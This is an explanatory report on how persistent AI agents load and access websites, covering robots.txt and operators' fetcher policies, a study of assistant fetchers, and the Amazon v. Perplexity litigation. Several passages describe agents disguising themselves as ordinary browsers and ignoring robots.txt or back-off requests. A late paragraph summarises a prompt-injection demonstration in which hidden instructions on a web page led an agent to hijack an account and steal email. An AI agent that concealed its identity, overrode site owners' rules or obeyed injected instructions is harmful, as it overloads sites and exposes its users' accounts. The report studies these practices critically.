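A persistent agent doesn't try to read a whole site, so much of the crawler evidence doesn't apply to it directly. An agent asked about Jimmy Carter visits a page that is probably already cached. The bug at Read the Docs is a closer parallel, because much of a persistent agent's job is to check the same pages for changes. Agents can also run searches with a user's own filters, such as dog-friendly two-bedroom flats near a certain school, and the server has to compute the results each time.

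The number of agents matters as much as what each one does. Suppose 1% of 10 million agents watch the same product page, each checking it every five minutes. Each of these 100,000 agents would make 288 checks a day. Even at one request per check, the shop would get 28.8 million requests a day, or about 333 a second. That is roughly 25 times the traffic that overwhelmed the research database at Pratt. It is also more than the 200 requests a second that an OpenAI crawler sent to Game UI Database, according to HostingAdvice. The site's founder compared the experience to a two-week attack.

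If each answer is 100 kilobytes, the shop sends out about 2.9 terabytes a day. At the price per terabyte that Read the Docs paid, this would cost around $200 a day, which is negligible for a large retailer but not for a volunteer project. Peaks could also be much higher than the average of 333 requests a second. If every agent started on the five-minute mark and finished within ten seconds, the server would receive 10,000 requests a second and then none for almost five minutes. Operators can easily avoid this by staggering the checks.

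Proof-of-work would do little to discourage them. An agent that drives a real browser can solve the puzzle and keep the cookie, just as a person's browser does. Suppose the shop required a new solution for every check, and each solution took 65,000 attempts. A processor core making a million attempts a second could still handle about 1.3 million checks a day. The operator would need about 22 cores for all 28.8 million, a trivial number for a company that already runs a virtual machine for each user.

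The operator could remove nearly all of this load by fetching the page once every five minutes and letting all 100,000 agents read that copy. The shop would then get 288 requests a day. If the operator alerted the agents whenever the copy changed, users would learn of a price cut about as quickly as before. Ten operators doing this separately would make only 2,880 requests a day. EFF, a digital rights group, has proposed that AI companies use shared data providers so that they don't each have to scrape every site. Sharing takes some organisation even within one company, because Petrillo and Müller found that several teams at a large company may each take the same data from Wikimedia without knowing about the others.

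A shared copy helps most when a site has no cache of its own or recomputes an identical page for every visitor. A site with a good cache could answer most of the 28.8 million requests with little work, because they are all for the same page. Neither a shared copy nor a cache helps much if the 100,000 agents watch 100,000 different pages or run searches that nobody else has run. The number of requests would be the same, but far more of them would need fresh work from the server, as crawlers' requests do.

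Sharing also fails when the page depends on who is looking. An operator can't show one user's order history to another, so each agent has to fetch its own logged-in pages. Some shops set prices by membership, location or past purchases, so a copy made for one customer could mislead others. Sharing partly works for stock levels. A shared copy is good enough to show that a sold-out coffee machine is available again, but if only three have arrived, a four-minute-old copy may already be wrong. Each agent then has to check the shop's site directly before it buys, and the alert may send thousands of them there at once.

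## Robots.txt and visits made at a user's request

Robots.txt is the standard way for site owners to turn automated visitors away, but it works only if operators have their programs read the file and follow it. Most large operators now say that it doesn't fully bind a program that visits a page at a user's request.

Martijn Koster, who ran an early web search engine, proposed robots.txt in 1994. Some robots were flooding servers with requests, fetching the same files repeatedly or crawling parts of sites that were no use to a search engine. Operators followed the proposal as a custom. It became a formal internet standard, RFC 9309, only in 2022, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do*.

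### How the file works

The file sits at a fixed address on each site, such as example.com/robots.txt. This one might belong to a shop:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
Allow: /search/help

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Claude-User
Disallow: /members
```

Each group of rules starts with the name of a visitor, and the asterisk stands for any visitor that has no group of its own. A rule covers every address that begins with its path. The page /search/help matches two rules in the first group, and the longer rule applies, so visitors under that group may read that page but no other search pages. GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, may read nothing. Claude-User, the fetcher for Anthropic's assistant Claude, must stay out of the members' pages but may run searches, because a visitor with its own group skips the first one. An owner who overlooks this can write a group to restrict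 one bot and accidentally exempt it from the general rules.

Nothing on the server enforces robots.txt. RFC 9309 states that the rules are not a form of access control and advises owners who need to keep visitors out to use real security, such as a password. The file is also public, so listing a confidential folder there reveals its location.

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* that RFC 9309, a standard for crawlers, describes crawlers as automated clients and does not cover pages that a program fetches at a user's request. Google defines a crawler as a program that automatically discovers and scans websites, and a fetcher as one that typically makes a single request on behalf of a user. A persistent agent fits neither definition well. It often visits a page the user chose instead of discovering one, but it may request that page hundreds of times after a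 single instruction.

### Other courtesies

A well-behaved crawler also names itself in its user-agent string, ideally with a link to a page about who runs it. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* treats this openness as a basic norm of the web. Crawlers should also space out their requests. Some site owners add a Crawl-delay line to robots.txt to set the number of seconds between requests. This line isn't part of the standard, and Anthropic supports it but Amazon does not.

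A server in trouble can answer with an error code and a Retry-After header, which specifies how long to wait before trying again. Google's *Changelog* shows that in October 2026 the company added this header to its advice for site owners who urgently need to slow its crawlers, which already supported it.

Two further headers prevent needless downloads. A site uses Cache-Control to state how long a visitor may reuse its copy of a page, or whether it may store one at all. An ETag is a short label for the current version of a page, and a visitor can ask for the page only if the label has changed. If it hasn't, the server sends a brief "not modified" answer. The crawler that cost Read the Docs more than $5,000 skipped this kind of check.

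### What the operators promise

Of seven large operators, only Anthropic clearly commits its fetcher to robots.txt. It tells site owners that all three of its bots follow the file and that blocking Claude-User in it stops Claude from retrieving their pages for users. This promise covers crawlers and fetchers, but Anthropic deals separately with the browsers it hosts for agents such as Duet, its forthcoming personal agent. Site owners therefore can't assume that blocking Claude-User also blocks those browsers.

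OpenAI lets site owners control its training and search crawlers through robots.txt. But it says that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, because users initiate its visits. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI's earlier wording applied the file to all three bots. Owners could easily miss the change, since some trade coverage still describes ChatGPT-User as obeying robots.txt.

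Google says its user-triggered fetchers, including Google-Agent, "generally ignore robots.txt rules". Can AI See It's *Perplexity-User* quotes documentation in which Perplexity takes the same position on its fetcher of that name. Google publishes Google-Agent's name and IP addresses, so a website owner can still block it at the server. In November 2026, Google also published a guide for owners who want to let it in.

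Meta has widened its exemption from robots.txt. In 2024, Meta said that Meta-ExternalFetcher might bypass the file because it fetched individual links at users' request. Meta has since added that the fetcher supports "evaluating and improving agentic AI capabilities", including helping AI navigate websites to complete tasks. This work serves Meta at least as much as the user, so the original reason for the exemption doesn't cover it very well.

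Amazon says Amzn-User, which fetches live information for Alexa and other products, "may not follow all robots.txt directives" because a user can initiate its visits. This is in tension with Amazon's demand that Muse respect other businesses' decisions. Amazon had also listed ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's fetcher, in its own robots.txt, asking it to follow the kind of directives that Amzn-User may not always follow.

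Amazon's other terms are also looser than the robots.txt standard, RFC 9309. Its bots may use a copy of robots.txt up to 30 days old, although the company says changes take effect in about a day. The standard advises against using a copy for more than 24 hours. If Amazon's bots can't fetch the file, they behave as if the site had none, whereas the standard says a crawler that gets a server error should treat the whole site as off limits. This difference matters most to an overloaded site, which may be unable to deliver its robots.txt when it most needs visitors to stay away.

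Chen and colleagues found that the seventh operator, xAI, the maker of Grok, takes no position in its documentation. A website owner therefore knows less about what to expect from xAI than from Google, which openly refuses. The policies of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon use the word "may", so an owner similarly can't tell in advance which visits will follow the rules.

### A page checked overnight

Suppose a user asks an agent at 11 p.m. to watch a campsite's booking page for a cancellation. The agent checks the page every ten minutes until 7 a.m., making 48 visits. The campsite's robots.txt disallows all robots from its booking pages.

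The operators' best argument is that the agent is simply the user's browser. Chrome will open a page that robots.txt disallows if a person types in the address, and Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent* gives this as the logic behind Google's policy. Similarly, a screen reader turns a page into speech for a blind user, and nobody expects it to check robots.txt first. Scheduled visits have a precedent in feed readers, which have long checked for new items while their users slept, and Google counts Feedfetcher, which collects news feeds, as a user-triggered fetcher. In each case, the user chose the page and could have kept refreshing it by hand.

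Chen and colleagues suggest an opposing argument, that robots.txt arguably applies to a fetcher because, unlike a browser, it delivers the page to software and not to a person. In this case the software receives 48 copies of the page, and the camper may never see any of them, only a message if a pitch becomes free. Koster also proposed robots.txt partly because robots were fetching the same files repeatedly. News feeds are a weak precedent because sites publish them for software to check, whereas this campsite has asked software to stay away.

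As with the television errand, the browser argument is convincing for the first visit but much weaker for the other 47. OpenAI justifies its exemption by saying that ChatGPT-User doesn't crawl the web automatically, but that would be hard to say of an agent on a ten-minute timer. Obeying robots.txt would also inconvenience the camper fairly little, because the agent could tell her before she went to bed that the campsite doesn't accept automated checks. She might then phone in the morning, although she could lose the pitch to someone whose agent ignored the rule.

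Operators can accept rules about pace more easily than a ban. When an agent runs at 3 a.m., nobody is waiting for the result, so it can easily pause for two minutes if the server sends a Retry-After header, and a ten-second Crawl-delay wouldn't matter. An operator could therefore refuse to let robots.txt limit visits made for users and still follow the other courtesies without making its agent noticeably worse.

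### How assistants behaved in "Fetch, Read, Reuse"

Chen and colleagues tested several assistants by building two websites and asking the assistants about pages on them. One site sat behind Cloudflare with caching switched off, and the other answered requests directly, so the researchers could check whether Cloudflare affected the results. Each page contained codes that an assistant couldn't guess, so a correct code proved that the assistant had the page's content. Each address also included a tag identifying the assistant they had asked. The researchers could then check the server's log to see whether the assistant had fetched the page for that question or used an older copy.

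The tests ran from September 15 to November 10, 2026, mostly through the interfaces that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sell to developers. The researchers ran fewer tests on Google's Gemini because its tool kept failing on the two sites. They also entered questions by hand in the consumer apps of ten services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and Meta AI.

Of the three developer services, only Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt, and it had done so within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. The researchers saw no such request from ChatGPT-User and none that they could trace to xAI, and they conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour the file. This is very likely right for OpenAI, since it matches the company's own policy. The evidence on xAI is weaker, because its fetcher was disguised as an ordinary browser and the researchers couldn't have recognised its request for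 robots.txt if it had made one.

The test sites' robots.txt allowed every crawler to read every page, so the study could not test whether fetchers obey a ban. It does show that Anthropic's fetcher reads the rules. Of the ten consumer apps, one requested the file before its first page, and the researchers found no such request from five. Two never fetched a page, and the logs were unclear for Claude and Meta AI.

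To test back-off, the researchers had their servers return errors with an instruction to wait ten seconds. None of the three fetchers waited and then tried again, but they failed to do so in very different ways:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Service unavailable", wait ten seconds | 3–4 requests, retrying too early | 1 request | 5–7 overlapping requests |
| "Too many requests", wait | 1 request | 1 request | 5–7 overlapping requests |
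| Endless redirect | followed 1 | followed 9 | followed 57–77 |

The finding that every service ignored Retry-After is a little unfair to Anthropic. Its fetcher stopped after one attempt, which puts even less load on a struggling server than retrying after the requested delay. Only OpenAI's fetcher clearly retried too soon, and only for one of the two errors.

xAI's fetcher would be the hardest on a small site. It sent a median of six requests per question even when nothing was wrong, while the other two sent one. Its 8,286 requests came from 7,774 addresses on about 1,260 networks, so a limit on requests per address would hardly have touched it. When the researchers looked up 100 of its requests by hand, 62 came from internet or phone providers rather than hosting companies. None of the three fetchers ran the pages' JavaScript, however, so Anubis would keep them out.

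### Shared copies and stale answers

In every trial the researchers completed through the developer interfaces, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one customer's question using a page they had fetched for another customer. ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's app did the same between separate logins. Meta AI, DeepSeek and Qwen fetched the page again each time. The researchers also tested links that showed each account a different page, and found no case where one account received another's content.

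This sharing reduces the load on the site but undermines the operators' main argument, because a person's browser doesn't pass its copy of a page to strangers. An operator that keeps the page and uses it to serve other customers is doing part of a search engine's job, for which it would normally follow robots.txt.

The fetchers mostly disregarded the sites' instructions about reusing saved copies of pages. The researchers served pages with 19 different Cache-Control settings and asked about each page again over the next 80 minutes. OpenAI's fetcher kept every page for about half an hour whatever the setting, and xAI's never fetched any page a second time. Anthropic's also ignored the settings until mid-October, when it began fetching pages marked "no-store" again for each question. None of the three checked whether a page had changed, so every new fetch was a full download.

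Relying on old copies of a page leads to outdated answers. After the researchers changed a page, OpenAI could give updated answers from about 30 minutes on, while Anthropic and xAI kept giving outdated ones for a day or more. Anthropic's fetcher also didn't return to a repaired page during the test window of up to about 11 hours, and Claude kept reporting that the page was broken.

These tests covered fetchers answering single questions, not persistent agents, but they expose a problem for the campsite errand. If the agent relied on a fetcher that kept pages for a day, its 48 checks might send only one request to the campsite's server, and it would miss the cancellation. Anthropic lets developers ask for a fresh copy, which solves the camper's problem but makes the campsite send the whole page each time. With a request that used the ETag, the agent would get current information and the site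 would send the page only when it had changed, although the site might still have to work out whether it had.

### Growing use and uneven compliance

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Longpre and colleagues documented rapid growth in the restrictions site owners set in robots.txt and terms of service. Calvano (2025) found in *AI Bots and Robots.txt* that almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites had rules for GPTBot by July 2025. Smaller sites seem less likely to have rules for AI crawlers. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* reports that 13% of 668,523 sites had them in September 2026.

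Fetchers get less attention than training crawlers. Search Engine Journal reports that only 9% of European websites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. Owners may welcome visits from people's assistants, or they may not have heard of the newer names. According to the same report, ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had listed it in robots.txt. OpenAI's policy permits this, so a rule against ChatGPT-User may not keep it out.

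According to Chen and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that scrapers comply less as the rules get stricter and that AI search crawlers rarely check robots.txt at all. The first result makes sense if operators weigh what they lose by complying, since a scraper can slow down and still get the content but gets nothing if it accepts a ban. This makes robots.txt least reliable when site owners most want to keep a visitor out.

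Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* reports much better compliance, with bots following robots.txt 98.5% of the time across more than 5,000 sites. Known Agents sells a tool that writes robots.txt files, so it has an interest in those files working. Its figure also covers all kinds of bots. Search engine crawlers are the largest group in its traffic, at 22.8%, while AI assistants account for 3.8%. Assistants could therefore break the rules often without changing the overall figure much, and the figure may not include programs that pass for human visitors.

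### Agents without a published name

A site owner can write a robots.txt rule for a particular visitor only if they know its name. PPC Land's *meta-externalagent* says that naming a crawler gives publishers "something to point a rule at", and that without a name they have to guess at IP addresses. Robots.txt rules can't refer to IP addresses, so publishers can use those guesses only to block visitors at the server.

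Muse is difficult to name in a robots.txt rule. In Loosemore's test, its browser identified itself as Chrome on desktop Linux. An owner who added a group for "Muse" would be inventing a name that Meta has no obligation to recognise. Meta-ExternalFetcher is the name of a real Meta program, but Muse's browser didn't use it, and Meta says the fetcher may bypass robots.txt anyway.

The asterisk, which means "any visitor", offers a partial way round this. An owner can use it to close the whole site and then write a separate group for each crawler that is welcome. A nameless agent would fall under the general ban if its operator regarded it as a robot and had it read the file. But the ban would also turn away the visitors most likely to obey it: new search engines, archives and researchers' tools that the owner had never heard of and might have liked to admit.

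Published bot names also need upkeep. 404 Media's *Websites are blocking the wrong AI scrapers* (2024) reported that hundreds of sites trying to block Anthropic had listed bots it no longer used, apparently because owners had copied old instructions. Anthropic then set its current crawler, ClaudeBot, to respect the rules for the two older names. Operators could do the same for a new agent by applying existing rules against their fetchers to it until site owners had time to respond.

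In *Duet is a polite agent*, Loosemore (2026) found that a preview of Duet added "claude-agent" to its browser's user-agent string, and he called on Muse and Instinct to identify themselves too. The name lets a site owner at least count Duet's visits or refuse them at the server, whether or not its browser follows robots.txt.

Operators have a practical reason to hesitate before identifying their agents, because some sites block agents that do so. In small tests that Saxton (2026) ran in September 2026 for *The limits of Claude's web access*, CNN's server refused a request labelled as coming from Claude but returned a normal page to an ordinary request. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues tested two kinds of openly identified program on 555 merchants' sites, and neither could read the home page at 105 of them, including 43% of the 35 travel sites. Some of these sites probably block any automated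 visitor, as Booking.com did in Saxton's tests, so not all the failures happened because the programs identified themselves. But if a site turns away Duet and serves Muse because it can't recognise Muse, Duet's users get the worse agent, and Anthropic is at a commercial disadvantage because it told the site who was visiting.

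## Amazon v. Perplexity: who accesses a site when an agent does

When a person tells an agent to shop on a website, the law could treat either the person or the agent's operator as the one accessing the site's computers. In August 2026, a US appeals court decided in Amazon v. Perplexity that the person accesses them, at least when the agent works inside a browser on that person's own device. The case concerned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, which applies only to someone who "accesses" a computer. The decision deprived Amazon of a strong legal claim against Comet, but it may not protect agents such as Muse, whose browsers run on the operator's servers.

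### What the law requires

The CFAA makes breaking into computers a crime and also lets victims sue. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and thereby obtained information from a "protected computer". That term covers any machine used in interstate commerce, which includes any large online shop's servers. Amazon also had to show that the resulting loss was at least $5,000 within a year. It satisfied the trial court about its losses, so the appeal depended on the access requirement.

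Congress passed the first version of the law in 1984, worried by a series of computer break-ins and by the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager nearly starts a nuclear war by breaking into a military computer. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others to advise the appeals court, recounts that a congressional committee compared the offence to "breaking and entering". Few people used networks then, but opening any web page today involves someone else's computer, so a broad reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals.

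The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in Van Buren v. United States (2021), in which a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he could use for his work. It held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the test is whether a person may enter a system or a part of it, not why they enter. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, then held in hiQ v. LinkedIn that public web pages have no gate. Amazon accepts that the CFAA doesn't cover public websites, so its case depended on Comet's use of customers' password-protected accounts.

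### How Comet's Assistant shops

Comet is a browser with an optional agent, which Perplexity calls the Assistant. Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find a coffee machine on Amazon. The browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, where an AI model works out what to do next and sends back an instruction, such as to click on a search result. The browser carries out the click, which makes it request another page from Amazon, and the process repeats.

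Amazon's server therefore receives requests only from the user's browser. According to EFF's brief, the customer's password and the cookie Amazon uses to recognise a logged-in customer also stay on the device. But the screenshot can contain anything on the page. If the user asks the Assistant to look through past orders, details of those orders can reach Perplexity even though no Perplexity machine has contacted Amazon.

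### From the complaint to the amended complaint

According to Ropes & Gray (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Comet identified itself as Google Chrome, and Perplexity declined to adopt a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. After trying technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

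On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that she found Comet's access unauthorised because Amazon had not permitted it, even though users had. She barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to delete the customer data the agents had collected there. Perplexity appealed the next day. About a week later, two appeals judges suspended the order, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

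The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal in June and cancelled the injunction on August 4. It found that Amazon was unlikely to win on access and had offered weak evidence of irreparable harm. Amazon had complained that the Assistant made shopping worse, but SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) recounts that the judges thought customers would blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it. The judges also thought an injunction would limit consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

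Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10. The case went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed its amended complaint on September 21. Constantin reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. That accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns which machines contact Amazon, because the August decision depends on that fact.

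### The court's reasoning

The judges found that Perplexity's own servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how they then considered the harder question of whether Perplexity accesses Amazon's computers through the Assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the judges took that word to mean a person. They reasoned that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool the user employs to access Amazon's computers, and that Perplexity doesn't access them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

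The judges supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Although nobody was facing prosecution, the rule applied because the CFAA's words mean the same in civil and criminal cases. If Perplexity was violating the CFAA, its users might be guilty of helping it, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to expose shoppers to criminal charges.

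The argument about "whoever" doesn't settle whether the user or Perplexity accesses Amazon's site. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the definition the judges cited, which includes companies as well as individuals. Perplexity can therefore be a "whoever", and calling the Assistant a tool doesn't establish whose tool it is. A burglar who steers a robot through a window is still guilty, even though the robot isn't a person. With Comet, the user chooses the task and Perplexity's model determines the clicks, so both the user and Perplexity have some control. The decision for Perplexity rests on the user's own browser making every request, which is a reasonable place to draw the line but depends heavily on how Perplexity built its product.

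The judges' reasoning is thinner on the California claim. California's law defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer, and it also covers a person who causes someone else's access. An instruction from Perplexity's servers to click "Add to basket" arguably causes input to Amazon's computers. The judges answered that the law still applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person is the user. But access can have more than one cause, and the judges don't seem to have explained why Perplexity's instruction isn't one of them.

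### Power Ventures and BrandTotal

Judge Chesney's approach had support in Facebook v. Power Ventures, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website that brought together people's accounts on several social networks. With its users' consent, it also sent promotional messages through Facebook, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords with that third party, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In both this case and Comet's, users agreed, the platform objected and the company ignored a cease-and-desist letter.

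In August the judges distinguished Power Ventures because it was mostly about authorisation. The court in that case had assumed, without examining the point, that Power accessed Facebook's computers, and Power had directly caused messages to go out on Facebook's site. The judges compared Comet with the browser extension in Meta v. BrandTotal, a 2022 trial-court decision. The extension collected data that Meta had already sent to users' computers, and the trial court found that it wasn't accessing Meta's servers. The judges acknowledged that the Assistant does more than collect data passively, but Perplexity's servers also had no direct contact with Amazon's site.

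Power Ventures remains the law in the Ninth Circuit. Meta won that case when it was still called Facebook, and Amazon could now cite it against Meta's agent, Muse, which looks more like Power's service than Comet does.

### A cloud browser at three in the morning

The judges confined their decision to the CFAA and to the way the Assistant works on Amazon's site. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote. They didn't decide whether Perplexity might be liable under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property). In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray say the questions still open include how the law treats agents that contact a site directly instead of through the user's device.

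Suppose a user asks a cloud-browser agent such as Muse to monitor a coffee machine's listing on Amazon and check her past orders for filters that fit it. At 3 a.m., while she is asleep, a virtual machine in the agent operator's data centre logs in to her account with a stored password and opens her order history, then the product page.

There is a strong case that the operator of a cloud agent has accessed Amazon's computers. The operator's own machine requests the pages, receives them and holds the login, so the fact that saved Perplexity is missing. According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the June hearing that Comet could also be seen as the user giving Perplexity a key, with Perplexity then entering Amazon's computers. The court didn't adopt this view of Comet, but it describes the cloud agent well. The operator keeps the customer's password and uses it while she sleeps,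 and its software makes every decision after her one instruction the evening before.

There is also a good case that the user is the one accessing the sites. If someone rents a server and schedules a program to visit sites overnight, hardly anyone would say that the hosting company, rather than the renter, is visiting them. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's post, cites the Cablevision case, in which a cable company let customers record television on its servers. The court held that the customers made the copies because they had pressed the button. The concern behind lenity also applies, because a user who hands over her password might be helping a crime if the operator's access is illegal. Muse's Mac app sends its visits through the user's own connection, so if the operator were treated as the one accessing the sites, the same errand could be lawful when run from her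 laptop but hacking when run from Meta's data centre.

The hosting comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because an agent's operator supplies the model that chooses each page, while a hosting company doesn't decide what a customer's program does next. Cablevision's customers also picked the programme they wanted, but a user who asks only for the cheapest coffee machine may have the agent choose a shop she has never thought of. The CFAA requires intentional access, and it is hard to say that she intended to access that shop's site. The operator's staff may not have known about the visit either. A court could conclude that nobody had the necessary intent, which would leave the shop with no CFAA claim against anyone.

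The operator's legal risk is probably higher in the dispute between Amazon and Meta. Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, so Meta could not claim ignorance of the objection. If Muse then used a customer's account from Meta's servers, the facts would be close to Power Ventures. Accessing public product pages would be safer for Meta because of hiQ. Even so, the judges in the Comet case were reluctant to read an anti-hacking law broadly, and another panel might extend their reasoning to agents that run in the cloud.

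The decision gives operators a reason to change how their agents connect to websites. Wilson Sonsini advises them to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit. An operator that follows this advice will send requests through users' devices, which makes its agents hardest for site owners to tell from people. But users often close their laptops overnight, so an operator can't follow the advice fully and still offer an agent that works around the clock.

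### Disclosure and the freedom to choose a tool

Amazon's underlying objection is that Comet hides the fact that it is an agent. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, on the blog Educated Guesswork, quotes Amazon's original complaint, which accuses the agent of covertly posing "as a human customer". Amazon argues that it has a right to know who is using its private servers, and that it needs to recognise agents to protect customers from their security flaws. The Ninth Circuit didn't reject this argument. It found that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so it had no need to decide whether Amazon could make disclosure a condition of access.

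Educated Guesswork replies that browsers have always imitated each other. Many sites check the user-agent string and switch off features for browsers they don't recognise, so Chrome's own string contains the names Mozilla and Safari. The same reason explains why Comet copied Chrome's string, but not why Perplexity wouldn't mention the Assistant in it. A more honest reason for that would be that Amazon had already said it would block the Assistant if it could identify it.

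EFF thinks giving site owners this power is the greater danger. If a company could turn its stated preferences into criminal law, it could forbid any tool that changes how people see its site, including password managers and screen readers. EFF cites a 2020 letter in which Facebook threatened the small developer of Friendly, a browser that let people customise Facebook, under anti-hacking laws. It also notes that companies have used the CFAA against price-comparison services for decades. This is a fair concern here because Amazon has an interest in keeping shoppers in front of its advertisements.

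*Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies the same argument to journalists and researchers. Discrimination researchers use programs that pose as applicants for homes or jobs, and their work would be pointless if the programs had to identify themselves. The ACLU objects in particular to treating access as a crime because a company has sent a cease-and-desist letter, since a company could send one to anybody who investigates it. The brief cites a survey of 167 researchers which found that more than 100 studies of the social network X had been changed, delayed or abandoned, often for fear of a lawsuit. Researchers didn't fear only lawsuits under the CFAA, so a narrow reading of that law would only partly relieve their fear.

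These arguments are convincing against using a criminal law to enforce a shop's preferences, but less convincing as a reason for commercial agents to stay anonymous. A researcher can't test for racial discrimination openly, but an agent buying coffee filters can identify itself, although its user may then lose access to some shops. A disclosure rule could exempt research and still apply to Comet and Muse, but the CFAA contains no such rule, and a court can't easily add one.

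### Where liability falls

Goldman asks what the decision means for Perplexity's users, whom it treats as the ones accessing Amazon. If Perplexity isn't responsible, Amazon might sue them under the anti-hacking laws or on other grounds. Van Buren should protect most of them from the CFAA, because they have their own passwords and breaking a site's rules on account use isn't the same as bypassing an access barrier. They are more exposed under Amazon's terms of service, which they accepted when they opened their accounts. Amazon is unlikely to sue shoppers in large numbers, but it can close their accounts or interrupt them with warnings, as it did with Muse's users.

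Goldman also expects courts to look more closely at what operators do for their users. He argues that the law will treat an operator as the one acting once it does enough for them, though nobody has yet defined how much is enough. This would explain why Ticketmaster won its 2007 case against RMG, a company that supplied ticket brokers with automated buying software. Decisions would also be inconsistent and legal costs high, because each court would have to examine how a particular agent works. An operator the size of Meta can afford those costs more easily than a small developer can.

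One way to make the line less arbitrary is to ask who could most easily have prevented the harm. An AI agent can't pay damages or appear in court, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* points out, so a person or company has to be liable. The operator can prevent most of the harm that agents do to sites more easily than the user can, because it can space out an agent's visits or add its name to the user-agent string for all its users at once. A user who asks for a price alert doesn't see how many requests the agent sends and usually has no setting to reduce them.

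The same is mostly true of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and the agent's model follows them as if they came from the user. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by the browser company Brave, in which a user who had done nothing careless asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, and an attacker took over their Perplexity account and stole email. No known defence is complete, but a browser maker could limit such attacks by keeping what an agent does on one site separate from its access to others. If the instructions are in a product photo on Amazon, the browser can't simply block the page, because the agent has to read it to shop. Amazon could also check what sellers upload, so the site owner may sometimes be able to take the cheapest precaution.

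Users can more easily prevent harms that come from their own aims. The operator may not be able to tell whether someone ordering ten concert tickets is buying for a large family or planning to resell them, but the user knows. A user can also read a purchase request before approving it. But if the agent buys the wrong thing despite clear instructions, the operator was again better placed to prevent it, and the user may struggle to recover the money. Bristows' *Agentic AI* warns that customers may have very little recourse under their contracts with AI suppliers.

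Operators should not have to answer for every visit a site owner dislikes. If they did, they would have to follow the terms of millions of sites to avoid liability, and the owners would get the veto that EFF fears. It makes more sense to hold operators responsible for what they control, such as an agent's pace and security. Meta, for example, can slow down or stop Muse while the user is asleep. A volunteer who publishes a free browser agent has no servers from which to do either and never sees how people use it, so this approach would spare them.

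## From eBay v. Bidder's Edge to Bright Data: trespass and contract claims

The Comet decision concerned only the anti-hacking laws. Site owners can still sue for breach of contract or for trespass to chattels, which here means interfering with a server. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that such claims may be effective. California courts have applied both kinds of claim to automated visitors for more than 20 years.

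### Bidder's Edge and the fear of imitators

Bidder's Edge ran a website that let people search more than a hundred auction sites at once. About 69% of the items in its database came from eBay. Judge Ronald Whyte's ruling in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000) describes how the two companies failed to agree on a licence. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to search its site only when a user asked for something, as a fetcher does now. Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl eBay continually, partly to alert users to activity in particular auctions, much as a persistent agent does. eBay blocked 169 internet addresses, and Bidder's Edge got round the blocks by sending its requests through rotating proxy servers.

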